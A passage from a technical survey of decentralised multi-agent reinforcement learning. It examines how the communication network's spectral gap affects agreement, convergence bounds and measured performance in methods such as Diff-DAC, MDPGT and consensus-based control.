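For agents whose parameters are close, a bound on disagreement does limit the difference in behaviour. Let the score, the gradient of the logarithm of an action's probability, have length at most C. The gradient of a probability is that probability times the score. Adding up over actions, and using the fact that probabilities sum to one, gives

Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)| ≤ C‖θ − θ′‖

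for two policies π and π′ with parameters θ and θ′. The left side is the L1 difference between the policies in state s.

Now let rewards lie between 0 and R, let δ be the largest L1 difference in any state, and let V and V′ be the two policies' value functions. Write Q′(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and following π′ afterwards. Then

V(s) − V′(s) = Σₐ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] Q′(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) − V′(s′)],

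where the expectation is over the next state s′ under π. Since Q′ is at most R/(1 − γ), the sum is at most δR/(1 − γ). If D is the largest difference between V and V′ in any state, then D ≤ δR/(1 − γ) + γD, so

D ≤ δR/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single different action can change all the rewards that follow, and the other because the agent can choose differently at every step. The bound can be halved to δR/(2(1 − γ)²), because the probabilities that rise and those that fall each change by δ/2 in total.

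The halved bound is nearly exact in some tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it slips, and nothing after that. One policy never slips, and another slips with probability δ/2 at each step. The table compares their returns for γ = 0.9, where the best possible return is 10. It uses C = 1 and sets the agent's distance from the centroid to the earlier disagreement bounds for 16 agents with α = 0.01 and G = 1.

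| Network | Distance from the centroid | Bound on lost return | Loss in the slipping example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Star | 0.150 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Ring | 0.187 | 9.4 | 4.6 |

The agents' policies are almost interchangeable on the hypercube. On the ring, the bound allows a loss of nearly the entire return, and the slipping agent loses almost half of the return.

All this assumes that each agent acts in its own copy of the environment. If the agents share one environment, their L1 differences add up, and the bound can grow in proportion to K.

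### Diff-DAC

Valcarcel Macua and colleagues call their method Diff-DAC, short for diffusion-distributed actor-critic. Agent k has a critic with parameters xₖ and an actor with parameters θₖ. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent acts in its own task, following its own policy, and estimates the advantage Â of each action from its own rewards and critic.
2. It moves xₖ by α times the average of Â times the gradient of its value estimate, then averages the result with its neighbours' critics.
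3. It moves θₖ by η times the average of Â times the score, then averages the result with its neighbours' actors.

The agents exchange parameters but no states, actions or rewards. Unlike agents in a shared environment, they don't need to estimate the team's average reward, because each agent's reward is the right one for its own task and averaging the actors combines the tasks' gradients.

Averaging the critics produces one value estimate that must compromise between all tasks. A pole at a given angle may be easy to keep from falling if it is short and hard if it is long, but the critic's input doesn't include the length. In the simplest version of Diff-DAC, agents subtract the critic's estimate from the discounted rewards of the rest of the episode. Because the estimate depends only on the current state, it doesn't bias the gradient. A second version, based on the standard algorithm A2C,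 updates the parameters before an episode ends and uses the critic to estimate the remaining rewards, so the compromise biases the gradient.

Valcarcel Macua and colleagues justify averaging both sets of parameters by treating the tasks as a single task whose transition probabilities are the average over all of them. They state that the best policy for this averaged task is also best for the original problem, but this is not true in general. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in state A and nothing in state B, which it can never leave. In one task it stays in A forever, and in the other it moves to B after one step. With γ = 0.9 the returns are 10 and 1, with a mean of 5.5. In the averaged task the agent leaves A with probability 1/2 at each step, and the return is only 1.82. The averaged task in effect picks one of the tasks at random at every step, whereas each real agent keeps the same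 task. The mistake affects the simplest algorithm less than its derivation, because the agents in that algorithm measure returns in their own tasks.

#### Why the agents reach a common policy

The convergence theorem states that every agent's parameters converge to the centroid with probability one. It assumes that the network is connected, W is doubly stochastic with at least one positive diagonal entry, the gradients change at a limited rate, their noise has bounded variance, and the parameters stay bounded. It also assumes that the step sizes shrink over time, with an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares.

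The published proof starts from the same recursion for disagreement as the bound αGλ/(1 − λ). It then requires ‖W − J‖ < 1, which it derives from the claim that the absolute values of the entries in each column of W − J add up to less than 1. On the 16-agent ring they add up to 1.625. The inequality still holds for symmetric W, because ‖W − J‖ equals λ. It can fail with one-way links, as in the earlier three-agent example, where σ = 1 even though W meets all the theorem's conditions on it.

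When W is symmetric, a direct argument shows that disagreement d(t) tends to zero with probability one. Let eₜ be the step size at round t times the size of the differences between the agents' updates, including noise. Since the parameters stay bounded and the squared step sizes have a finite sum, eₜ tends to zero with probability one. Disagreement obeys d(t+1) ≤ λ(d(t) + eₜ), so once eₜ stays below some number e, disagreement settles at or below eλ/(1 − λ). This holds for every e > 0, so the bound can be made as small as we like. For one-way links, the same argument works over blocks of several rounds.

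The theorem covers deep neural networks because it concerns only agreement among the agents. Another theorem shows that the centroid reaches a stationary point, but it relies on assumptions that Valcarcel Macua and colleagues say do not hold for the deep networks in their experiments.

### How Diff-DAC performed against central training

Most of the experiments used 25 agents with one task each. The centralised comparison had a single actor and critic that learned from all the tasks.

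The simplest version of Diff-DAC was tested on swinging up and balancing pendulums or poles on carts, with different masses and lengths. The agents formed a random network with about four members per neighbourhood. A centralised version received the same amount of data. It learned faster at first on the pendulum but was unstable on both problems, while Diff-DAC was slower and steadier. The comparison somewhat favours Diff-DAC, because the researchers deliberately chose an algorithm whose correlated samples make central training unstable, and left out the usual remedies.

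In a simpler balancing task, Diff-DAC reached a higher final return than the centralised version. It also beat Dist-MTPS, an earlier distributed method, even though Dist-MTPS learns a separate policy for each task.

The A2C version ran on a ring, where λ is 0.979 for 25 agents and averaging alone takes about 218 rounds to cut disagreement a hundredfold. The tasks were swinging up a two-link robot arm (Acrobot) and making a simulated one-legged robot (Hopper) move under different body masses or winds. Diff-DAC matched the centralised version on Acrobot and did better on both Hopper problems. Agents that each trained on a single task, with 25 copies of it, scored highest on their own tasks.

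These runs kept the learning rates fixed, so the theorem doesn't guarantee full agreement. At the end of training, parameters varied across the agents by 3.1% to 3.6% of their mean value, compared with 59% to 116% for the single-task agents. Agents scored only 0.07% higher on their own tasks than on other agents' tasks, which is well within the noise.

The researchers also tested the Acrobot policies on two arms that none of the agents had trained on. An agent loses one point per time step until the arm reaches its goal, so scores closer to zero are better.

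| Policy | Training task | Easy new task | Hard new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task agents | −82.1 | −80.0 | −163.8 |
| Diff-DAC | −109.4 | −48.8 | −122.6 |
| Centralised | −115.6 | −53.4 | −141.8 |

Diff-DAC had a better average than the centralised version in every column, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped each time. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues suggest that sparse communication acts as regularisation and leads agents to better local optima. Differences in training settings may also have contributed, since the two versions were tuned separately. The centralised version used a learning rate of 0.002 and updated every 5 steps, while Diff-DAC used 0.0007 and updated every 60 steps.

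Two further tests, each on a single task, varied the network. With 25 agents, those with neighbourhoods of about a sixth of the team learned slightly more slowly than those with neighbourhoods of a third, but reached a similar final score. With 100 agents, the final score was higher. On a ring of 14 agents, learning slowed as links failed more often, but the agents approached similar final performance even when each link failed 80% of the time.

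### Tracking the policy gradient

Gradient tracking can remove the persistent differences between the gradients of agents with different tasks. *MDPGT* (Jiang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) combines tracking with a way of reducing the noise in policy gradients. Its agents have no critics. Each one records a trajectory h, the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode, and computes a gradient estimate g(h; θ) by multiplying the sum of the scores by the discounted sum of the rewards.

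Such estimates are very noisy, so each agent reuses its previous estimate. Its running estimate u follows

uₜ = g(hₜ; θₜ) + (1 − β)[uₜ₋₁ − υ g(hₜ; θₜ₋₁)],

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket compares the old estimate with what the new trajectory implies about the old policy's gradient. If the policy has barely changed, the noise from hₜ is almost the same in both gradients and largely cancels. With β = 1, the formula gives the ordinary policy gradient.

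The factor υ corrects for the fact that hₜ was generated by the new policy, whereas estimating the old gradient requires trajectories from the old policy. It is the probability of the agent's actions in hₜ under the old policy divided by their probability under the new one. If every action in a 50-step episode were 5% more likely under the old policy, υ would be about 11.5. The theory assumes that the variance of υ is bounded, which is easier to satisfy when the policy changes slowly.

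Each agent then runs ordinary gradient tracking with uₖ in place of its raw gradient, and averages its policy parameters with its neighbours'.

#### Where the spectral gap enters

Suppose the agents must reduce ‖∇J‖², the squared length of the gradient of the average return, to ε. Once the number of updates T is large enough, Jiang and colleagues' bound on ‖∇J‖² falls as 1/(KT)^(2/3). Each agent therefore needs on the order of ε^(−3/2)/K trajectories, or ε^(−2)/K without the initial batch of trajectories that this result requires. Neither count contains λ, and for ε = 0.01 the second is ten times the first, ignoring constants.

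The network appears in the terms that fade faster, which all contain the factor λ²/(1 − λ²)³. For 16 agents, this is 1.4 on the hypercube and 931 on the ring. The theorem also limits the step size, and this turns into a minimum number of updates that grows like

K²λ³/(1 − λ²)⁶.

By this formula, the ring needs about 290,000 times as many updates as the hypercube before the guarantee applies. With the theorem's constants, the hypercube needs at least 2.3 million updates and the ring at least 660 billion.

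These numbers reflect the proof more than the method. Another condition in the proof makes the largest allowed step size proportional to λ when λ is small. In a fully connected network with equal weights, λ is 0, so the condition allows no learning, even though this network is the best one for agreement.

The experiments used five agents that moved to separate destinations on a grid and lost a point for each collision. They trained for 50,000 episodes of 50 steps. After about 15,000 episodes, tracking and noise reduction together gave higher rewards than noise reduction alone, and both beat plain decentralised policy gradients. Rewards were similar on a fully connected network, a ring and a bipartite network. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for their result that the network stops mattering late in training. For a ring of five with weights of 1/3, however, the theorem requires at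 least 88,000 updates, so the runs were too short for it to apply. That ring also has a λ of only 0.54, so the network could make little difference.

The experiment also differs from the analysis in that collisions make each agent's return depend on the other agents, not only on its own policy. Since the destinations differ, a common policy can work only if each agent's input shows which destination is its own.

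### Several learning steps between exchanges

Agents can save messages by taking τ learning steps before each averaging round. If each step can push the agents apart by αG, disagreement obeys d ≤ λ(d + ταG) from one exchange to the next, so the long-run bound is τ times as large as with one step per round. Disagreement from independent noise grows only like √τ. For 16 agents on the ring, τ = 3 raises the bound from 0.187 to 0.56. Cutting α to a third brings it back to 0.187, but the agents then make no more progress per message than before.

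*A Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Ren, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) adds a correction that removes the persistent part of this drift. Its agents share one environment, and they can have different roles because each keeps a copy of the whole team's policy. They average these copies but never share their critics.

Each agent's critic then estimates only that agent's own future reward, and the agent's gradient measures how everyone's policies affect that reward. When the warehouse loses 1 by shipping stock to a neighbour that gains 3, its gradient lowers the probability of shipping in its copy of the policies. The neighbour's gradient raises that probability three times as strongly in its own copy, so averaging the copies favours shipping. No agent needs the team's average reward, but every agent has to observe everyone's actions, and each message contains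 the policies of all K agents.

In each round, an agent takes τ steps. At each step it trains its critic, moves its policy copy along its estimated gradient, and adds a correction that stays the same throughout the round. It then exchanges one message with each neighbour, updates a variable for each link, and uses these variables to compute the next round's correction. The correction pulls neighbouring copies together and, near a solution, cancels the difference between the agent's own gradient and the average gradient, much as tracking does.

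The method uses no mixing matrix, but the graph's Laplacian plays a similar role. Let a be its smallest nonzero eigenvalue and b its largest. In the proof, each exchange multiplies a squared measure of disagreement by a factor between 1 − a/b and 1 − a/(2b), plus new drift. This factor is between 0.62 and 0.81 on a ring of five, and between 0.96 and 0.98 on a ring of 16. The factor does not depend on τ, because the allowed strength of the correction shrinks as τ grows.

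During the local steps, the copies move away from the centroid's position at the last exchange. The mean squared distance is at most

12τα²s + 24τ²α²‖∇J‖²,

plus a term for the disagreement left from earlier rounds. Here s limits the mean squared error of an agent's gradient estimate. The part due to the gradient estimates' errors grows like √τ in distance, and the part due to the gradient itself grows like τ.

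#### What the local steps save

To bring ‖∇J‖² down to ε, the stated requirements are order 1/(τε) exchanges and order 1/ε³ samples. The best linear-critic methods need order (1/ε) ln(1/ε) exchanges and (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) samples. The extra samples go into training the critics, which here are multi-layer neural networks. ε cannot fall below a level set by how well those networks can represent the true values.

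The theorem's guaranteed number of exchanges falls by a factor of τ only if α stays fixed as τ grows. The main term of the bound is proportional to 1/(ατT) after T exchanges. But the theorem requires α ≤ 1/(2√3 Lτ), where L limits how fast the gradient changes, so ατ cannot exceed 0.29/L. Once α reaches this limit, more local steps do not reduce the guaranteed number of exchanges.

The analysis also assumes that agent k's data come from all agents acting on agent k's copy of the policy. In a shared environment, each agent acts on its own copy, and the copies differ between exchanges. The assumption holds exactly only if each agent has a simulator of the whole team.

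Ren and colleagues tested the method with τ = 3 on a ring of five agents that moved to assigned landmarks. It achieved a higher return than four other decentralised methods after the same number of communication rounds. However, it used one round per episode while the others used two or three, so it had trained for two or three times as many episodes by that point. Counting rounds also ignores message length.

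### When the network also couples the agents' dynamics

So far, the communication network has affected only how agents learn. In some control problems, agents also act on what their neighbours do, so the same network affects the team's behaviour after learning ends. Babazadeh (2026), in *Federated Policy Gradient for Dynamic Consensus*, studies identical linear systems that should bring their physical states together, such as vehicles that should match speeds. Each agent adds up the differences between its state and its neighbours' states, then multiplies the sum by a shared gain that the agents have to learn.

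A single number per agent shows what the graph does. Suppose that without control, every agent's state grows by a factor g > 1 per step, and the shared gain is f. A pattern of disagreement that belongs to the Laplacian eigenvalue μ is then multiplied by g − μf at each step. The agents reach agreement if this factor lies between −1 and 1 for every nonzero eigenvalue, so f has to be larger than (g − 1)/a and smaller than (g + 1)/b. Such a gain exists only if

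b/a < (g + 1)/(g − 1).

| 16 agents | a | b | b/a | Largest g that one gain can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 16 | 16 | 1 | no limit |
| Hypercube | 2 | 8 | 4 | 1.67 |
| Star | 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.13 |
| Ring | 0.152 | 4 | 26 | 1.08 |
| Path | 0.038 | 3.96 | 103 | 1.02 |

With g = 1, the agents average, f is the weight on each link, and some gain works on any connected network. When g exceeds 1, a gain strong enough for the slowest pattern may make the fastest one overshoot. The algebraic connectivity a alone does not determine whether some gain works. A star of any size has a = 1, but its b equals K, so for g = 1.2 some gain can control a star of 10 agents, but no gain can control a star of 11.

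For systems with several state variables, Babazadeh limits the difference b − a instead of the ratio. The limit gets tighter as the future cost of disagreement under the current gain rises. If the difference is small enough, the worst pattern of disagreement costs at most c/(c − 2) times as much as the average one, where c > 2 measures how far below the limit the network is. Under a second, stronger condition, any gain with a zero gradient in the region that learning passes through is the best possible gain, and policy gradients converge to it at a geometric rate.

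The learning algorithm uses a central server and assigns each nonzero Laplacian eigenvalue to one agent, which simulates a single system with its feedback scaled by that eigenvalue. The agent estimates the gradient by trying small random changes to the gain. The server averages the estimates, updates the one shared gain and sends it back. The agents' policies therefore never disagree, but the method requires knowing the eigenvalues of the whole network.

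Learning starts with a small discount factor γ, because the undiscounted cost is infinite without a working gain. In the single-number example with g = 1.2, doing nothing has a finite cost if γ is below 1/1.44, or about 0.69. The server raises γ to 1 in stages, improving the gain at each one.

In a simulation of 25 agents with four state variables each, the gain became stabilising after about 220 gradient steps, and all 20 trials succeeded. On ten other networks with two-way links, Babazadeh compared the method with earlier ones that fix the form of the gain and tune only its overall strength. The new method found a working gain on all ten networks, while one earlier method found one on four networks and another on a single network.

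The theorem does not explain this success. With the costs and system matrices of the ten-network test, it requires b − a to be below 0.1 for undiscounted costs. In any network with two-way links of equal weight, b − a is at least 1 unless every agent is linked to every other. The limit is easier to meet with one-way links. In a tree where each agent listens only to its parent, all the nonzero eigenvalues equal 1, so b − a is zero for any number of agents. Babazadeh ran the method on such trees with 5, 21 and 85 agents whose dynamics differed at random. The largest team took the longest to start improving but ended with a slightly lower cost than the smaller ones.

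## Does a larger spectral gap make agents learn better in practice?

A larger spectral gap lowers the bound on disagreement, but low disagreement is useful only if it leads to better estimates and policies. The results of experiments that compare networks depend on whether the agents' data differ and how the experimenters choose the step size.

### How training time should grow with the network

Duchi and colleagues derived a prediction for dual averaging, in which each agent keeps a running total of gradients. In every round, the agent averages its total with its neighbours' totals and adds its own latest gradient. It then sets its parameters to minus the step size times the total, moving them back into the allowed region if necessary. Its final answer is the average of its parameters over all rounds.

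Suppose W is symmetric, no gradient is longer than G, and R reflects how far the optimum is from the starting point. With a step size of R√(1−λ)/(4G√t) in round t, every agent's cost after T rounds exceeds the minimum by at most

(8RG/√T) · ln(T√K)/√(1−λ).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching an error of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/(ε²(1−λ)) rounds. The table applies this estimate to a team that grows from 100 to 900 agents. Each message count is the number of rounds times the number of links.

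| Network | Rounds grow like | Factor for rounds | Factor for total messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | K² | 81 | 729 |
| Square grid | K | 9 | 81 |
| Expander with a fixed number of links per agent | constant | 1 | 9 |

An earlier analysis of a similar method had guaranteed only that order K³/ε² rounds suffice on any network. Duchi and colleagues also proved that, for any network, there is a problem on which dual averaging needs at least order 1/(1−λ) rounds to reach a fixed accuracy, so the number of rounds does depend on the gap in the worst case.

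In simulations to test the prediction, 100 to 900 agents connected in rings, grids or random networks with five links per agent trained a linear classifier. Each agent held one labelled example, and 5% of the labels were wrong. As predicted, the number of rounds needed for every agent to get within 0.1 of the minimum loss grew quadratically with the number of agents on rings, linearly on grids and hardly at all on the random networks.

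This test favours the prediction in two ways. Each agent has one example, so the agents' data differ as much as they can. The step sizes also came from the formula above, which made them nine times smaller on the ring of 900 agents than on the ring of 100. Part of the slowdown comes from these smaller steps, and the simulation does not show how the large ring would do with its best step size.

### Rings that keep up with complete graphs

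Neglia, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized gradient methods*, studied the opposite situation, in which agents hold similar data. They compared a ring with a complete graph on three tasks: predicting the position of a CT scan slice with a linear model, recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) with a small neural network, and recognising objects in photographs (CIFAR-10) with a network of 11 million parameters. Between 10 and 100 agents trained with the same step size on both graphs, all starting from the same parameters.

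When the researchers divided the data at random, the loss curves for the ring and the complete graph almost overlapped. The table gives the measured iteration at which the ring's loss exceeded the complete graph's by 10% of the total improvement during training. It also gives the iterations implied by a classic bound and by a refined bound that Neglia and colleagues derived.

| Task | Agents | Examples per agent and step | Classic bound | Refined bound | Measured |
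|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices | 100 | 128 | 1 | not within 1,200 | not within 1,200 |
| Digits | 16 | 500 | 1 | 260 | not within 1,190 |
| Digits | 64 | 128 | 1 | 24 | not within 1,190 |
| Photographs | 16 | 500 | 1 | 250 | not within 1,040 |
| Digits, one digit per agent | 10 | 500 | 1 | 7 | 100 |

In the last row, each agent received all the images of one digit, and the network made a large difference.

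The earlier waiting time of K/(1−λ)² is too long to explain this. For a ring of 16, it is about 6,200 iterations, ignoring constants. Another theorem that Neglia and colleagues cite needs about K⁵/(1−λ)² iterations, or roughly 400 million for the same ring.

#### Where the classic bound loses accuracy

Neglia and colleagues identified three reasons why the classic bound exaggerates the effect of the network:

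- It uses the full size of the agents' gradients instead of the differences between them. For 100 agents on the CT task with 128 examples per step, this alone makes the bound 7.8 times too large.
- It treats gradient noise as if it were part of the expected gradient. An agent's new noise is independent of its current distance from the centroid, so the noise cancels on average when disagreement feeds back into the cost. On the photographs with 128 examples per step, this accounts for a factor of 3.4.
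- It assumes that all disagreement is in the slowest pattern. On a ring, counting every pattern reduces the bound by a factor of about 1.5.

Together, the three factors made the classic bound between 3 and 63 times too large when the data were divided at random. When each agent had only one digit, the bound was only 1.4 times too large, and the third factor caused almost all of the excess. The classic bound therefore fails mainly because it does not distinguish agents with similar data from agents with different data.

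#### Faster rounds on a sparse network

Agents on different networks can make equal progress per iteration but take different amounts of time to train. Neglia and colleagues also simulated 16 agents whose computing times followed records from a real cluster. The ring finished training first, even though messages arrived instantly on every network.

In a complete graph, every agent waits for the slowest one. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of being slow in any round, at least one of 16 agents is slow in 56% of rounds. An agent on a ring waits only for itself and its two neighbours, and at least one of those three is slow in 14% of rounds. Delays still spread around the ring, but only one link per round.

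### A larger gap with worse results

Vogels, Hendrikx and Jaggi (2022), in *Beyond spectral gap*, found a case where the network with the larger gap trained worse, which the experiments with rings and complete graphs did not show. They had 32 agents train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, all drawing at random from the same dataset, and tuned the learning rate (the step size) separately for each network. The star has a gap of 0.031 and the ring 0.013, but after 2,500 steps the star had the higher training loss. It also became unstable at learning rates where the ring stayed stable.

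The same thing happened with 64 agents, a different model and pictures of clothing, where the spectral gaps were 0.016 for the star and 0.003 for the ring.

#### Averaging allows larger steps

Vogels and colleagues explain the results through the learning rate. When agents share the same data, averaging cancels some of the noise in their gradients, so they can take larger steps. In standard theory, by contrast, agents on a network with a small gap must take smaller steps so that they all stay close to the centroid.

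In the paper's simplest example, the loss is half the squared distance from the optimum, and the noise vanishes at the optimum. With 100 parameters, an agent learning alone does best with a step size of about 0.0098, which reduces its squared error by about 1% per round. For 32 fully connected agents, the best step size is 0.24, and the error falls by 24% per round. By the paper's formula, 32 agents on a ring fall between these two cases, with a best step size of about 0.056 and an error reduction of about 8% per round.

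Making the ring longer hardly changes how well the agents learn, although its spectral gap shrinks towards zero. An agent benefits mostly from the agents near it, and it has nearby agents on a ring of any length. At the best step size, agents agree closely with others a few links away but not with the whole team.

#### Counting effective neighbours

To measure this benefit, Vogels and colleagues imagine that each agent holds a single number. In every round, the agent multiplies it by √γ, where γ is here a decay between 0 and 1 (not the discount factor), and adds fresh noise. They compare the long-run variance of these numbers with and without averaging. The ratio is the effective number of neighbours:

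n(γ) = [1/(1−γ)] / [(1/K) Σ μᵢ²/(1−γμᵢ²)],

where the sum runs over all eigenvalues of W, including the 1 for agreement. If γ is 0, old noise disappears at once and only direct neighbours help. As γ approaches 1, noise lasts long enough to spread through any connected network, and n(γ) approaches K.

For the image classifier, a decay of 0.951 fitted the results best. The formula gives these values for 32 agents:

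| Network | Spectral gap | Effective neighbours, γ = 0 | Effective neighbours, γ = 0.951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.031 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Ring | 0.013 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| Hypercube | 0.333 | 6.0 | 24.3 |
| Complete graph | 1 | 32 | 32 |

The star does badly because nearly all of its patterns of disagreement die out slowly, while only a few of the ring's do. This is also why noise affected the star more in the earlier comparison of eigenvalues.

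Across all the networks tested, including trees and networks that change from round to round, the effective number of neighbours matched the order of the training losses much better than the spectral gap did. In a more direct check, Vogels and colleagues repeated 100 training steps 100 times from one saved model and measured how strongly the agents' models varied together. The pattern closely matched the simple noise process.

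The measure is harder to use in practice than λ because γ depends on the task and the step size. In the main comparison, the researchers chose γ to fit the training results it was meant to explain. A designer would have to estimate γ from trial runs, but could compute λ from the averaging weights alone.

#### How the two studies fit together

Neglia and colleagues found that the choice between a ring and a complete graph hardly mattered, while Vogels and colleagues found large differences between networks. The learning rate can explain much of this difference in results. Vogels and colleagues found that averaging sped up learning only slightly at small learning rates, and that most of the gain came from being able to use larger learning rates. A comparison that uses the same moderate learning rate for every network can miss that gain.

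Vogels and colleagues tested agents with different data only in the simple example, where they moved the optimum of each of the 32 agents slightly away from zero. Training at first looked the same as with identical data, because every agent was still far from its optimum and the gradients pointed roughly the same way. The differences mattered later, when the gradients began to conflict. This suggests that the effective number of neighbours predicts early progress and the spectral gap becomes more relevant near the end of training, at least for agents with persistent differences.

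The earlier experiment by Takezawa and colleagues kept λ fixed, so it isolates the effect of the other eigenvalues better than comparing a ring with a star, which differ in λ as well as in other ways.

### When some agents count more than others

Comparing gaps can also be misleading when the team's goal gives agents unequal weight, for example because some have more data. Let cₖ be the weight of agent k's cost, with the weights adding up to K. To reach the weighted goal, the agents can either multiply each cost by its weight cₖ and average with a doubly stochastic matrix, or leave the costs unscaled and use a matrix whose rows sum to one and whose long-run influences are proportional to cₖ. Unlike in the earlier star example, this unequal influence is intended.

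In *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026) proved that gradient tracking can converge faster with a row-stochastic matrix than with a doubly stochastic one, even if the row-stochastic matrix has a smaller spectral gap.

This is because the harm from disagreement depends on a weighted sum, Σ cₖ‖xₖ − x̄‖², in which an important agent's error counts more. For row-stochastic weights chosen by their rule, x̄ is the weighted average of the agents' parameters, and each round multiplies the square root of this sum by at most λ. For a doubly stochastic matrix, λ limits only the unweighted sum, and the guaranteed factor for the weighted sum can be as large as λ√(c_max/c_min), which may be above 1.

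Suppose three agents form a line and have weights 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so agent 1 counts for 93% of the goal. If their numbers are 0, 1 and −1, the plain mean and the weighted mean are both 0.

| | Spectral gap | Numbers after one round | Weighted sum of squares, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis weights | 0.33 | 0.33, 0, −0.33 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Row-stochastic weights | 0.20 | 0.02, −0.50, 0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

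With Metropolis weights, the unweighted sum of squares falls from 2 to 0.22, but the weighted sum rises because agent 1 takes on a third of agent 2's error. With the row-stochastic matrix, agent 1 gives agent 2's value a weight of only 0.018. Metropolis weights still work better for some other starting values, because the slowest-decaying pattern of disagreement decays even more slowly under the row-stochastic matrix. Which version is better depends on where learning creates the disagreement.

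To build the row-stochastic matrix, agent k with dₖ neighbours gives each neighbour l the weight (1/dₖ) · min(1, cₗdₖ/(cₖdₗ)) and keeps the rest for itself. The example leaves out the small extra weight that Liu and colleagues put on each agent's own number to prevent oscillation. Each agent only has to tell its neighbours its weight cₖ and its number of links dₖ.

The paper's conditions for a faster row-stochastic version lead to the network design rule that an agent's number of links should be proportional to its weight. An important agent with few links is a bottleneck because it can only spread its information slowly.

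### Can too much agreement hurt exploration?

In reinforcement learning, agents generate their own data, and agents with identical policies tend to explore the same parts of the task. This is a possible reason to prefer less communication even when bandwidth is not a constraint.

Adjodah and colleagues compared communication networks between learning agents and found that sparse random networks did better than complete graphs. A possible explanation is that agents with different neighbours make different updates, so the team searches more policies at once.

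The earlier coordination game shows when that argument works. In that game, two agents get stuck at the poorer agreement from 2/9 of all starting points. Suppose four pairs play separate copies of it from random starting points.

- If the pairs average their policies at the start, they all get stuck together with a probability of about 5%.
- If they never communicate, each pair gets stuck with a probability of 22%.
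- If they learn separately and then all copy the best pair, they get stuck only if all four fail, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

Diversity alone makes the average pair worse off here. It helps only if the team can identify a good policy and spread it. Averaging gives good and poor policies equal weight, unlike methods that favour policies with higher rewards.

Such results may have other explanations. Networks differ in how much noise they remove, so each has its own best step size, and comparing two networks at the same settings can favour either one. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues suggested that regularisation explains why sparse communication did well in their experiments. A sparse random network can also have a large gap, so its success against a complete graph does not show that slow mixing helps. A more informative test would train agents on networks that have large and small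 gaps but the same number of agents and links, tune each network separately, and measure how much the agents' policies still differ.

### Value targets on a changing network

Reinforcement learning experiments often compare learning algorithms rather than communication networks. Varela and colleagues tested their method, DNA-MARL, on teams of two to four agents that each saw only part of the state. For every communication round, the method drew a new random set of links, always the same number. The agents averaged their value targets and, periodically, their critics and actors.

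The tasks included collecting fruit that a single agent may be too weak to lift, covering landmarks without colliding, and chasing a faster prey, where only the agent that catches it earns points. The table shows each method's highest average return at any of 41 checkpoints, over ten random seeds.

| Method | Fruit collecting, hard | Landmarks | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised training | 0.53 | −92.19 | 26.63 |
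| DNA-MARL | 0.52 | −91.96 | 26.09 |
| Averaging critics only | 0.41 | −93.49 | 19.63 |
| Independent learning | 0.45 | −94.39 | 19.10 |

DNA-MARL had the best return, or one statistically indistinguishable from the best, in five of the six tasks. The critic-averaging method did worse than independent learning on all three fruit-collecting tasks. That method also relied on a learned reward model, so the table alone does not isolate the effect of what the agents average. An ablation that added one kind of averaging at a time is more informative. Averaging the value targets improved returns clearly in the chase and somewhat in hard fruit collecting. In the chase, it lets every agent learn from any agent's catch.

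A version of the method based on Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without a separate actor, gave less consistent results. In the chase it scored 15.8, about the same as independent learners (15.5) and well below centralised training (23.3). On the landmark task, independent learners did best and centralised training worst, so being close to a centralised method is not always a sign of good learning.

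The published comparisons do not vary the number of links, so they do not show the effect of λ. Teams this small also mix quickly. With three agents and just one random link per round, Metropolis weights halve the expected squared disagreement each round.

### Seven buildings and a shared power limit

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) uses averaging to enforce a limit that no agent can check alone. In the simulation, seven buildings with solar panels and batteries buy electricity from a grid. Each building's agent tries to keep that building's costs low, but the buildings' combined average use must stay below 27% of peak demand.

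The researchers represented the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty on grid power use. Each building's policy takes the multiplier as an input, and the building uses less grid power when the multiplier is high. The policies learn separately beforehand, with many different multiplier values. When the buildings then operate together, each raises its own multiplier if it uses more than its share of the limit and lowers it if it uses less. After each change, the building averages its multiplier with its neighbours' multipliers. Averaging therefore happens during operation instead of during policy learning.

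#### Comparison with a central controller

The benchmark was a central controller, called an oracle, that set one price from the whole team's consumption. Both versions used the same policies for 3,000 time steps, with ten random seeds.

| | Averaged prices | Central price |
|---|---|---|
| Average grid use (limit 47.14 kWh) | 44.887 kWh | 44.888 kWh |
| Energy cost | $872,978 | $872,229 |
| Final price | 1.49 | 2.11 |

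The averaged version cost 0.086% more, with an uncertainty of 0.075 percentage points, and both versions met the limit in every run.

Without averaging, the team also stayed below the limit, but only by postponing demand indefinitely. The two buildings with the highest demand raised their prices to the maximum of 15, and the backlog of unmet demand kept growing. The team therefore needed communication to find a workable solution.

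The nearly equal costs do not show that the averaged price was correct. The two prices differed by 0.62, but grid use differed by only about 0.001 kWh. The policies hardly react to the price in this range, so much larger price errors would also have gone unnoticed in this comparison. The prices may differ because each building takes a plain average of its neighbours' prices. This gives buildings with more links more influence, as in the earlier star example, so the common price follows a skewed average of consumption.

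#### The disagreement bound in this setting

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also prove that, with m averaging rounds per step, the disagreement between prices is at most αGλᵐ/(1−λᵐ), where G bounds how much the buildings' constraint values differ from their mean. This is the familiar bound with λᵐ in place of λ, although the average here is weighted by each building's number of links. They then use it to bound how far the team can exceed the power limit, assuming that the policies change gradually with the price.

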